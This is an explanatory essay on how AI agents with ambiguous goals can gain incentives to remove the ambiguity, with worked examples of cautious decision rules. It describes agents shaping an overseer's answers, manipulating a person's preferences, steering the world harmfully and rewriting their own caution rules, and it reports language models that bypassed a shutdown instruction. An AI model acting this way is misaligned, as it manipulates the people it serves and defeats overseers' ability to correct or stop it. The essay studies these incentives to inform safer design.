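# Incentives to remove goal ambiguity by changing the world or the overseer

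## Goals that translate in more than one way, and three cautious rules

An artificial agent has an ambiguous goal when the people who set it could have meant more than one thing, and the different meanings call for different actions. A cautious designer can let the agent act only where the meanings agree, have it plan for whichever meaning would turn out worst, or have it ask a person. Under each of these rules, the agent may get more done once the ambiguity is gone, which gives it a reason to remove the ambiguity. It could do this by finding out what people meant, but it could also change the world until the meanings no longer call for different actions, or influence the person who answers its question.

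Careless wording can make a goal ambiguous, but so can learning, even when the goal was perfectly clear at the start. To see how, it helps to keep an agent's beliefs apart from its aims. The beliefs sit in a *world model*, which *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines as any approximation of the environment's transition function, meaning the probabilities with which each action takes the world from one state to another. The aims sit in a *utility function*. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes it as a function $u$ that attaches a number to every trajectory $\tau$, a trajectory being a complete run of states, observations and actions. Once the agent settles on a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen and done so far), its world model gives a probability to every trajectory. The value of the policy is then its expected utility,

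$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)],$$

where $Q_\pi$ is that distribution over trajectories. A utility maximiser picks the policy with the highest $V$.

The function $u$ takes its inputs from the world model. Levine holds the model fixed for simplicity, but concedes that real agents also revise theirs. After a revision, the model may no longer contain the inputs that the agent's old utility function needs.

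### A corridor with one cell too many

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's "ontology" is the set of states and objects in its model. Suppose an agent uses a classical physics model and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined in terms of moving atoms. If the agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is unclear what it should do about the temperature.

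One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about the outside world, and any signal reaching the agent is only a proxy for it. Crises may also be rarer than the physics example suggests. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that what humans value belongs to high-level models of the world, which contain things like tables and chairs, so people keep their values when their theory of physics changes. This helps only while the high-level model itself remains valid.

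De Blanc proposes to translate the goal. Let $U$ be the utility function on the old model's states. Find a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, then value each new state by the old state it corresponds to. The map may hedge, so that a new state corresponds to one old state with some probability and to another with the rest. The translated utility of a new state $s'$ is the average

$$(U\circ\phi)(s')=\sum_{s}\phi(s\mid s')\,U(s).$$

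To find $\phi$, de Blanc fits it jointly with a second map going the other way, so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the prediction back should give a result close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and for what the agent expects to see. De Blanc measures distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A simple program starts from random maps and makes changes that reduce the total distance. The program got stuck in several different places, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs.

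In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. The goal de Blanc gives it is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best-fitting map, new cells 1 and 2 correspond to old cells 1 and 2, and new cells 4 and 5 to old cells 3 and 4. The new middle cell corresponds to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and to old cell 3 with probability 0.496. This small difference is not meaningful, because the corridor is symmetrical and the mirror image of the map fits equally well. The goal is unchanged by the translation, with utility 1 for the new right end and 0 everywhere else.

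It comes through because the right end is a place that both models pick out. Now change the goal to "stand in old cell 3". This variation, along with every number worked out from it below, is an addition made here and not de Blanc's. The translation formula gives new cell 4 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 a utility of 0.496, as though standing in the middle were about half a success. But nobody who asked for old cell 3 had half a success in mind. Either the middle cell counts as part of what used to be old cell 3 or it doesn't, which leaves two readings:

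- a **narrow** one, which accepts only new cell 4;
- a **wide** one, which accepts new cells 3 and 4.

The figure 0.496 comes from averaging the two readings, with weight 0.504 on the narrow one and 0.496 on the wide one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) observes that in general, an agent that maximises the average of several possible goals behaves exactly as if it were certain that the average was its goal.

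A better theory of translation might help pick the right reading. Levine describes a partial result of this sort, the "natural latents" of Wentworth and Lorell, which are conditions under which the internal concepts of two models must translate into one another. The conditions tolerate some approximation, but they apply to models that make equivalent predictions. The four-cell and five-cell models make different predictions, since the first predicts three steps from wall to wall and the second predicts four. An agent usually replaces a model because it predicted something wrongly, so the result helps least in the cases that cause the ambiguity. More observation won't identify the right reading either, because the agent can know exactly how many cells there are and which one it is in, and still not know whether the middle one counts.

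### Three cautious rules

An *interpretation* is a candidate reading of the goal, written as a utility function over the agent's current world model. Given interpretations $u_1,\dots,u_n$, let $V_i(\pi)$ be the expected utility of policy $\pi$ according to $u_i$. The *default*, $\pi_0$, is the policy that a cautious rule compares other policies to, and is usually to do nothing. The *overseer* is the person or group whose answers determine which interpretation the agent follows.

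To apply the rules, suppose the agent starts in new cell 2, stays there by default, and receives a penalty of 0.1 for each step under both interpretations.

| Plan | Narrow interpretation | Wide interpretation | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in new cell 2 (default) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step, to new cell 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Two steps, to new cell 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under the **agreement rule**, the agent may carry out a plan only if every interpretation rates it at least as good as the default:

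$$V_i(\pi)\ \ge\ V_i(\pi_0)\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The agent may walk to new cell 4 but may not stop at new cell 3, because stopping there is worse than staying at home under the narrow interpretation. The rule is meant to keep the agent from serving one interpretation of its goal at the expense of another.

The idea comes from economics. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, describes people who cannot put a single probability on uncertain events and so hold a set of probability distributions. Such a person leaves the status quo only for an alternative that is better in expectation under every distribution in the set, which may be why investors avoid opportunities they find hard to evaluate. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, picture the distributions as a panel of experts,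 each with a veto. In both papers the experts disagree about facts but share one utility function. The comparison here has the same form, except that the experts agree about the facts and differ over what is worth having.

Vetoes often keep an agent from acting. In *SafeCommit*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) test a version of the veto for AI agents whose stored memories may be out of date or planted by an attacker. Their controller lists the states of affairs that the evidence leaves open and lets the agent act only if the action is safe in all of them. If an agent remembers that a folder holds disposable files, but somebody may since have turned it into a shared folder, the agent may not delete it yet. In their simulation, an agent that acted on the single most plausible state of affairs did something unsafe in 41.2% of episodes. The veto reduced this to 2.5%, but the agent gave up on 52.8% of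 episodes. When the controller could also run up to two checks, such as looking up who owns the folder, the agent never gave up, and unsafe actions stayed at 2.6%. It completed 97.4% of its tasks, up from 44.7% with the veto alone. These ambiguities concern facts rather than goals, and the true state of affairs was always on the list, so the percentages are weak evidence about deployed agents. The checks in *SafeCommit* have few side effects and reveal what is already the case, but the veto would also allow the deletion if the agent first moved everybody's shared files somewhere else.

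The **maximin rule** has the agent choose the plan whose lowest value across the interpretations is highest:

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{i}\ V_i(\pi).$$

In Bastianello and colleagues' account, the most pessimistic expert now evaluates each plan. In the corridor, the agent goes to new cell 4, whose worst score is 0.8.

This rule guards against disasters that nobody thought to mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot whose designer wants it to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer tries out the reward on terrain without lava and so never gives lava a penalty. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through lava. Their robot instead treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. Many reward functions, including some that penalise lava heavily, would have produced the same good behaviour on the test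 terrain, so the robot considers a sample of them, plans for the worst case among them, and avoids the lava. In another version, two sensors that always matched during design give conflicting readings, so that some cells look like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

Taking a minimum across different utility functions makes sense only if their numbers are comparable, and the same paper reports that the choice of zero point matters. If every candidate scores one option at zero, that option wins unless all the candidates prefer something else. With the default at zero, the maximin rule therefore comes close to the agreement rule. The paper also acknowledges that the robot's pessimism makes it avoid unfamiliar good things, even a giant pot of gold, as well as lava. It predicts that asking the designer follow-up questions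 will be a better remedy.

That leads to the **deference rule**. When the interpretations disagree about what to do, the agent asks the overseer, receives an answer $a$ naming one of them, and acts on it:

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ V_a(\pi).$$

This rule is meant to stop the agent from deciding for itself what people meant. In the corridor, the interpretations have different best plans, so the agent asks which one is meant. It walks to new cell 4 if the answer is "narrow" and stops at new cell 3 if the answer is "wide". Stopping there takes one step fewer than the other two rules would require.

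The usual model of why an agent would ask its overseer is an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing what it is. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse a version in which the robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. They prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational human always stays under supervision. If the human sometimes errs, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty about what the human wants. A robot that is already sure has nothing to learn from the human and may do worse because of the human's mistakes. Under the deference rule, the overseer names an interpretation rather than approving a particular action, but the rule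 also relies on the human knowing something the agent doesn't. That assumption is less secure if the agent can influence the human's answer.

### Steering, answer shaping and rewriting the rule

*Steering* means changing the world so that the interpretations agree, without learning which of them is right. The walk to new cell 4 is a mild case, and so is the robot's choice of the target that both sensors recognise. In both cases the agent brings about a state that satisfies every interpretation, and the designers would probably be pleased. An agent could also steer harmfully, by filling new cell 3 with rubble. Nobody could stand there afterwards, so the interpretations would agree about every place left to stand, but anyone who cared about the middle cell would have lost it. The agent has no incentive to do that in this corridor, because new cell 4 is open and close by. An agent may have more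 to gain from drastic changes when the states that satisfy every interpretation are harder to reach.

*Answer shaping* means acting to change what the overseer says, rather than to find out what the overseer would have said anyway. Demski and Garrabrant compare a capable AI helping a human to an adult helping a toddler, who can be made to seem to want almost anything if the adult chooses the right questions. They also describe a cruder possibility, a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug, after which they are easy to satisfy. In the corridor, the agent ends up with 0.9 after the answer "wide" and 0.8 after "narrow", so if it scores itself by whichever answer comes back, it has a small incentive to get "wide". The overseer is part of the world, so changing the overseer's mind changes the world too, but answer shaping can leave the rest of the world as it was. It changes which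 interpretation the agent goes on to follow, whereas steering changes the situation that the interpretations judge and can succeed without any communication with the overseer.

An agent might also abandon caution by rewriting its own decision rule. Demski and Garrabrant raise this worry about quantilizers, agents that limit how hard they optimise by picking at random from the better part of a trusted set of actions. Such an agent has no special reason to keep that procedure when it improves itself or builds a successor, and the same worry seems to apply to the agreement, maximin and deference rules. Some language models have already tampered with an external safeguard. In an experiment that Benavoli and colleagues recount, researchers warned models that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown, and some rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction and carried on. The instruction was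 clear, so those models were not acting to escape ambiguity.

The distinction matters for safety because engineers can detect rewriting by comparing the rule before and after, or try to prevent it by locking the code. Locking the code doesn't stop an agent that steers or shapes answers, because that agent follows its rule exactly. Every comparison with the default comes out as the agreement rule requires, or the overseer really did give the answer on which the agent acts.

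## Stating exactly what a cautious rule compares

Each of the three rules compares numbers, but their wording doesn't specify which ones. "Every interpretation" could mean all the interpretations on the designers' original list, or only those the overseer's answers haven't ruled out. The rule could apply to the agent's next action or to everything the agent will ever do. The default could be the world as the agent found it, or the world as it would have become without the agent. The maximin rule also needs a common scale for comparing interpretations. Depending on these choices, an agent may have a strong reason to remove ambiguity or none.

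### Which interpretations judge the plan

In an invented example, an agent has two interpretations of its goal, A and B. Doing nothing is worth 0 under both, and so is talking to the overseer, who rules out B at the end of the conversation. The agent also has a plan that is worth 10 under A and −2 under B.

The *fixed set* contains the interpretations listed at the start, and the cautious rule evaluates the whole plan under all of them, whatever happens later. The *updated set* contains only the interpretations that the answers received so far have not ruled out.

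| What the rule compares | Talking | The plan, after talking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, whole sequence | Judged with the plan | 10 under A, −2 under B | B blocks the sequence |
| Fixed set, one step at a time | Passes | −2 under B | The agent may talk but not act |
| Updated set, one step at a time | Passes | 10 under A, the only judge left | The agent may do both |
| Updated set, whole sequence scored by whatever set remains at the end | Judged with the plan | 10 under A | Talking is worth 10 |

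In the third row, every step is permissible, but the agent has no reason to talk, because talking scores no better than sitting still. That changes if the step-by-step check is only a filter on an agent that plans ahead. Suppose the agent maximises the average of A and B and treats the filter as an obstacle. The plan averages 4, but the filter blocks it while B is still possible. A conversation would remove the block, so the agent now has a reason to talk, even though each step still passes the check.

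In the last row, the scoring itself creates the incentive. Let $I_0$ be the fixed set and $I_T$ the updated set at the end of trajectory $\tau$. The maximin rule can then score a policy in two ways:

$$F(\pi)=\min_{i\in I_0}\mathbb{E}[u_i(\tau)],\qquad G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{i\in I_T}u_i(\tau)\Big].$$

Talking and then acting scores −2 by $F$ and 10 by $G$. Doing nothing scores 0 by both, and acting without talking scores −2 by both. An agent that maximises $G$ therefore gains 10 from the conversation, even though the real result is −2 if B was right. Removing any interpretation can never lower an outcome's score under $G$, because the minimum of a list cannot fall when an item is removed. The agent scores the same 10 whether the overseer explained that nobody ever meant B or the agent talked the overseer out of it. Only a test of the learning process itself can distinguish those cases.

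Decision theorists have met a similar problem with beliefs. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) studies an agent that holds a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them, as if playing against a bookie who picks the distribution. Such an agent can make a plan and later want to abandon it. The paper traces this to a switch between two games that differ in what the bookie knows when he picks. By analogy, $F$ pits the agent against an opponent who must choose an interpretation at the outset. Under $G$, the opponent chooses at the end from the interpretations that remain, so the agent does better by leaving fewer of them.

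Updating the set of candidate reward functions need not create this incentive if something other than the agent's planner decides when to ask questions. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a simulated robot crosses a grid while a human's answers revise the probabilities of its candidate reward functions. The robot samples from those candidates and, in one version, plans using the lowest reward that any sampled candidate gives each cell. A separate procedure picks the questions likely to reduce uncertainty most, and runs for a number of rounds set in advance. The planner uses the answers but can't steer the questioning toward answers that would permit a plan it already favors. An agent that chose its questions according to what the answers would let it do next could do so.

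### A vote for every state of mind the AI could produce

The overseer in the invented case could only strike interpretations off a list, but people also change what they want, and an AI system can cause the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this to the standard model of sequential decisions. Besides the state of the world, their model tracks a person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the interpretations are now one person's judgements in different states of mind. The AI's actions can move the person from one $\theta$ to another. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

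In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates being shown one at −100, but one showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further showing at +100. The totals for three showings, calculated here from those numbers, depend on whether the current Bob or the changed Bob rates them.

| Who rates the three showings | Total |
|---|---|
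| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks roughly maximise the moment-by-moment total. They liken the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished responses, to the total at the end. Scoring by the final Bob makes the same kind of comparison that made talking worth 10, and it rewards converting him even if the system acts only once. The moment-by-moment total favours conversion only from the third showing.

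They propose a stricter test. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward according to $R_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, and $\Theta$ contains every cognitive state that the person could reach under some policy. This is the agreement rule with a fixed set, whole policies and inaction as the default. Doing nothing always passes, so they add a second condition, Pareto efficiency. The chosen policy must be one that no other passing policy beats under some reward function without doing worse under another. They call the combination *ParetoUD*.

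ParetoUD resists answer shaping because $\Theta$ includes every reward function the agent could bring about, and the agent cannot remove any of them by its choice of actions. If the agent turns Bob into an enthusiastic conspiracy theorist, the original Bob's −300 still counts and blocks the policy. The conspiracy theorist has a veto too, even if he never comes to exist, so an agent with more ways of changing people's minds can face more vetoes. Steering remains possible, since the test allows any change to the world that every reward function rates at least as highly as inaction. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designers know every reward function and how each one arises. If a reward function is missing from $\Theta$, it cannot block a policy.

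A cautious rule can end up recommending inaction. Carroll and colleagues work out what ParetoUD recommends in five examples, and in four of them it is the default. One of the four concerns Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would be glad of once she had started. The numbers in her example are the same as in Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana, but a rule based only on the numbers can't distinguish the two cases, and ParetoUD recommends doing nothing in both.

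ParetoUD does sometimes allow influence. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI could talk Taylor into either. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all rate staying undecided as the worst outcome, so ParetoUD permits a push in either direction but doesn't determine which. Charlie's case is less comfortable. He drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, after which he drinks two. Charlie's possible selves are unanimous, so ParetoUD selects this influence, but their unanimity doesn't settle whether it was acceptable to frighten him. Carroll and colleagues mark the case as hard to assess.

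Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings, and conclude that robustness alone makes alignment trivial. Taylor's case suggests this is too strong as a general claim, but neither paper measures how often real disagreements leave room to act. Kanwal and Tran would rather limit how far a system may change a person. One of their limits requires that the person's final preferences not lead them to reject what happened. Converted Bob would easily satisfy that limit, so most of the protection has to come from their other limits, which include bounds on manipulation. Carroll and colleagues accept that their test is conservative. When no action passes, they suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

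### Common scales and zero points

ParetoUD only compares numbers from the same reward function, so doubling all of one function's numbers, or adding 20 to each, doesn't change any verdict. Under other ways of scoring, these changes can alter the verdict.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which scoring each moment by the person's current reward function overrides a preference that all of the person's reward functions share. Under the first function, being left alone is worth 5 and being influenced is worth 0. Influence gives the person a second function, under which being left alone is worth 25 and being influenced is worth 20. Being left alone is worth 5 more under both functions, but a system that adds up rewards as they arrive will choose influence because the second function has larger numbers. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them twice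 and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The incentive to influence comes entirely from where the second function's zero point is set. If 20 is subtracted from both of its values, the difference between them stays the same, but the best total becomes 15, which the system earns by leaving the person alone. (The three-step totals and the subtraction are additions made here.)

The maximin rule has a similar weakness. It is hidden in economic models such as *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (Faro and Lefort, 2019), which use a single utility function throughout. Suppose one plan is worth 10 under A and 3 under B, while another is worth 4 under each. The maximin rule picks the second, because its lowest score is 4 and the first's is 3. Doubling all of B's numbers doesn't change B's ranking of the plans, but it raises the first plan's lowest score to 6 and leaves the second's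 at 4, so the rule now picks the first.

The lava-avoiding robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has to settle both the scale of its candidate rewards and the stretch of behaviour over which it takes the minimum. With $\xi$ for a trajectory, $s_t$ for the state at time $t$ and $w$ for a candidate reward function, the two options are

$$\max_\xi\ \min_w\ \sum_t w(s_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\xi\ \sum_t\ \min_w\ w(s_t).$$

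The first finds the single candidate under which the whole trip looks worst. The second finds the worst candidate for each state separately and adds up the results, which can be more pessimistic. Suppose a trip has two steps, worth 5 and then −1 under A, and −1 and then 5 under B. The trip is worth 4 under either interpretation, but the state-by-state method takes −1 at each step and gives it −2. Both options use a fixed set of candidates, so the choice between them is separate from whether a conversation can remove a judge. In the talking example, both give −2 because A and B differ over only one step.

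In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the state-by-state version substantially more robust. They suspect that this is because their approximation gives the robot only a limited sample of reward functions. The state-by-state version can use one sampled function that treats lava as terrible and a different one for grass, but the whole-trajectory version needs a single function that captures the worst case for every kind of terrain at once. The advantage might disappear with a better sample.

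They also tried three reference points. One gives the starting state a value of zero under every candidate, which makes the robot tend to stay put when the candidates disagree widely. Another gives the average behaviour from the training environment a value of zero, so the robot falls back on that behaviour. The last compares a trajectory with all the others available under the same candidate. The training average worked best, which they think is probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. A designer can't just accept the software's default zero point, and there seems to be no general recipe for setting it.

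An alternative is to compare policies by their regret, which *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines as the value a policy loses under a reward function compared with the best policy for that function. The agent picks the policy whose largest regret across the interpretations is smallest. Adding a constant to one interpretation's numbers no longer matters, although multiplying them still does. In the talking example, doing nothing has a regret of 10 under A, while the plan has a regret of 2 under B, assuming that no available policy scores above 0 under B. The agent therefore carries out the plan without needing to talk first, even though the plan scores below doing nothing under B. Minimising the largest regret removes the incentive to talk first in this example by giving up the guarantee that the outcome is at least as good as the default under every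 interpretation.

### Steps, whole plans and the default

With a fixed set of interpretations, checking each step separately is stricter than checking the whole plan, provided that the check looks far enough ahead. Let $D_i(h)$ be the expected utility, under interpretation $i$, if the agent does nothing from history $h$ onwards. Suppose the rule allows an action only if it doesn't lower the expected value of $D_i$ for any $i$. Then $D_i$ never falls in expectation from one step to the next, and at the end of the trajectory it equals the utility the agent has achieved. Therefore $V_i(\pi)\ge V_i(\pi_0)$ for every interpretation, which is the agreement rule for whole plans.

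The reverse doesn't hold. In the corridor, the full walk to new cell 4 would have satisfied both interpretations, but a step-by-step rule keeps the agent where it started because, under the narrow interpretation, stopping after the first step scores lower than staying put.

If the set of judges is updated between steps, guarantees for the individual steps no longer add up to a guarantee for the whole sequence. B's guarantee covers only the conversation, because B is no longer among the judges when the agent takes the next step. Every step in the talking example can therefore pass while the sequence as a whole leaves B worse off by 2.

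The argument also fails if the check looks only at immediate results. Carroll and colleagues describe a reader who enjoys clickbait when it first appears and then loses trust in the recommendations. Judged one step at a time, clickbait is the best choice. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) deals with delayed effects by comparing two imagined futures. In both, the agent does nothing from now on, but in one of them it also skipped its last action. That paper concerns penalties for side effects rather than disagreements between interpretations, but both need a default, and it finds trouble with the obvious candidates:

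- If the default is the **starting state**, the agent can earn a better score by interfering with changes that would have happened without it. Where the overseer's opinions count as part of the state, those changes could include the overseer's own second thoughts.
- If the default is **inaction since the start**, the agent may finish its task, collect the reward and then undo the effects, so as to bring the world back towards what it would have been. The paper calls this *offsetting*.
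- If the default is **inaction from the previous state**, the reason for offsetting disappears, because each comparison starts from a world that already contains the agent's earlier actions.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that offsetting is sometimes exactly what people want, and that doing nothing is not always safe. For example, it is dangerous for a car to stop steering halfway round a bend. An unsafe default also weakens the veto. If doing nothing were worth −3 under B in the talking example, the plan at −2 would be better under both interpretations, so the agreement rule would allow it without any conversation. Some systems also have no natural way of doing nothing. For their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

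### Committees with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) also uses vetoes like those of the agreement rule. It models incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, as a committee that must agree unanimously. If one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever pizza it has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap back and forth for free. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences that don't run in a circle, that it wastes nothing, and that nobody can exploit it, which made vetoes look like a stable design.

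*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) withdraws the second claim. In its example, two people share a pizza and receive random offers to trade it for another. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza.

| Pizza | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John blocks any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before the offers arrive, they can sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, and both gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members of a vetoing committee have an incentive to bargain away their vetoes until the committee acts like a single utility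 maximiser. They took up the question because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down, and they think any such proposal must get around their argument.

The contract recovers gains that are lost when each trade can be vetoed separately. Moving from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni raises David's score from 1 to 2 and John's from 2 to 3, so an agreement rule that judged the two trades together would accept them without a contract. If ParetoUD can choose randomised policies, its options already include any contract the agent could carry out, so no contract can improve on its choice for every interpretation.

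This works only if the agent sticks to the plan it judged at the start. Suppose the pair have made the first trade and the default is now to keep what they have. David holds a pizza worth 3 to him and blocks the move to one worth 2. John foresees this and blocks the first trade. Wentworth and Lorell notice a related oddity in their own model, where the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest replacing each member's immediate utilities with values that account for future trades, which would require the contract to be a policy that can respond to new information. They also warn that members with different beliefs about future offers might not find a contract that suits both. That difficulty doesn't arise for interpretations, because they share the agent's one world model.

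An agent with a fixed set can have a reason to sign the contract, which benefits both members by the values they started with. The same agent has no reason to remove B through the conversation, because the plan that follows would still count as −2.

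## Calculating the gain from moving the world to where interpretations agree

In an invented example, a town asks an agent to improve a park that has a stagnant pond. Under interpretation A, this means giving people more to do in the park, and under B, making room for wildlife. The agent can leave the park as it is, turn the pond into a swimming pool (plan A), fence it off as a nature reserve (plan B), or fill it in and sow a meadow. The meadow would be a modest improvement for both walkers and insects. Filling in the pond also removes the only thing in the park that A and B differ on, so we call this plan *merging*.

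| Plan | Value under A | Value under B | Lower of the two | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the park alone (default) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A, the pool | 10 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Plan B, the reserve | −2 | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| Merge, the meadow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that maximises expected value and thinks A and B equally likely builds the pool or the reserve. An agent that follows the maximin rule chooses merging. The agreement rule allows merging but blocks the pool and the reserve, because each is worse than the default under one interpretation.

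One way to measure the incentive is to remove merging from the agent's options and see how much it loses by its own scoring. The maximin agent drops from 3 to 0, so it would give up as much as 3 to get the pond filled in. The expected-value agent loses nothing, whatever probability $p$ it gives A. The pool is worth $12p-2$ and the reserve is worth $10-12p$, and at least one of these is always 4 or more, so an expected-value agent would never choose the meadow at these values.

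How strongly a cautious agent favours merging depends on how little it claims to know. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, set out the standard model of caution about unknown probabilities. A person who holds a set $C$ of probability distributions values an act $f$ at

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP,$$

the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it. In the park, the unknown is which interpretation is right, and the maximin rule is the extreme case in which $C$ contains every possible value of $p$. Suppose the agent is instead sure that $p$ lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The pool is now worth at least 3.4, which beats the meadow. Merging wins only if the range extends below 5/12 and above 7/12.

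Vetoes weaken in the same way. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* applies a unanimity rule and a worst-case rule to the same set of distributions. If the agreement rule uses such a set, it allows the pool as soon as every distribution gives A a probability of at least 1/6. So in this example, fairly weak evidence about what the town meant is enough to remove the incentive to merge.

### What a question is worth

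Now suppose the agent can ask the overseer what the town meant, and the overseer answers truthfully. Asking reduces the payoff by $c$, which could represent money, delay or a penalty that the designers attach to interruptions. The agent then builds the pool if the town meant A and fences off the reserve if it meant B, so asking is worth $10-c$ under either interpretation. (In the earlier example, talking to the overseer ruled out B whatever people had meant, so the plan was still a loss under B.) Merging is better than asking only if $c$ is more than 7.

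| Agent | Best result without asking | Asks if $c$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at even odds | 4 | 6 |
| Maximin, merging available | 3 | 7 |
| Maximin, merging unavailable | 0 | 10 |

The maximin agent will accept a higher penalty for asking a question than the expected-value agent will, even when it can merge. Being able to merge changes what the agent does when the penalty $c$ is between 7 and 10, because it would otherwise have asked. If $c$ reflects the true burden of a question, it is hard to blame the agent, since the meadow scores higher than asking under both interpretations. But $c$ may be wrong. Designers who are tired of interruptions might set it to 8 when the town would gladly have spent ten minutes on an answer, and the agent would then fill in the pond unnecessarily.

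Merging is also more attractive when the overseer's answers are unreliable. If the overseer names the right interpretation with probability $q$, asking is worth $10q-2(1-q)-c$, or $12q-2-c$, where $c$ is what the agent loses by asking. Merging is then better than asking if $c$ is above 4 when $q$ is 3/4, or above 1 when $q$ is 1/2. An overseer with $q$ below 1/2 is a worse guide than chance, and if $q$ falls below 5/12, the agent prefers merging even when $c$ is zero.

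### Tossing a coin between the plans

An answer that is right half the time carries no information, yet it is worth $4-c$ under both interpretations. The agent could get the same benefit without losing $c$ by tossing a coin. Before the coin lands, the lottery between the pool and the reserve has an expected value of $(10-2)/2=4$ under each interpretation, which is better than the meadow.

*Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) gives the simplest form of the argument, using a game in which either of a player's two actions could lose an amount $M$. If the player chooses between them by flipping a fair coin and the opponent cannot randomise, the worst expected payoff is zero.

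Howard Raiffa made the same point in 1961 about people who dislike bets with unknown odds, and Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) based an experiment on it in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. One urn contains 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another contains 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Participants bet on white, green or yellow, and win if the experimenter draws that colour. Betting on white wins 49% of the time, while letting a fair coin choose between green and yellow wins 50% of the time, whatever the second urn contains. Betting on white is like sowing the meadow because the result is predictable but slightly worse than a coin toss between two unpredictable options.

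When participants could bet only on one of the three colours, 45% bet on white. In another group, which first watched videos about an imaginary coin toss, 58% did. The experimenters offered other participants a fourth option, in which a third party would toss the coin and the experimenters would place the bet accordingly. With that option available, 37% bet on white without watching the videos and 23% after watching them. Each of these four groups had between 54 and 60 people. The gap between 58% and 23% is too large to plausibly be due to chance, although the researchers thought of that comparison only after seeing the data. The effect of the videos also depended on which ones people saw. Another 44 people watched only a video making the case for the toss, and 27% of them bet on white even without the fourth option. The groups in which 58% and 23% bet on white also watched a second video,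 which pointed out that the chance of winning is unknown again once the coin has landed.

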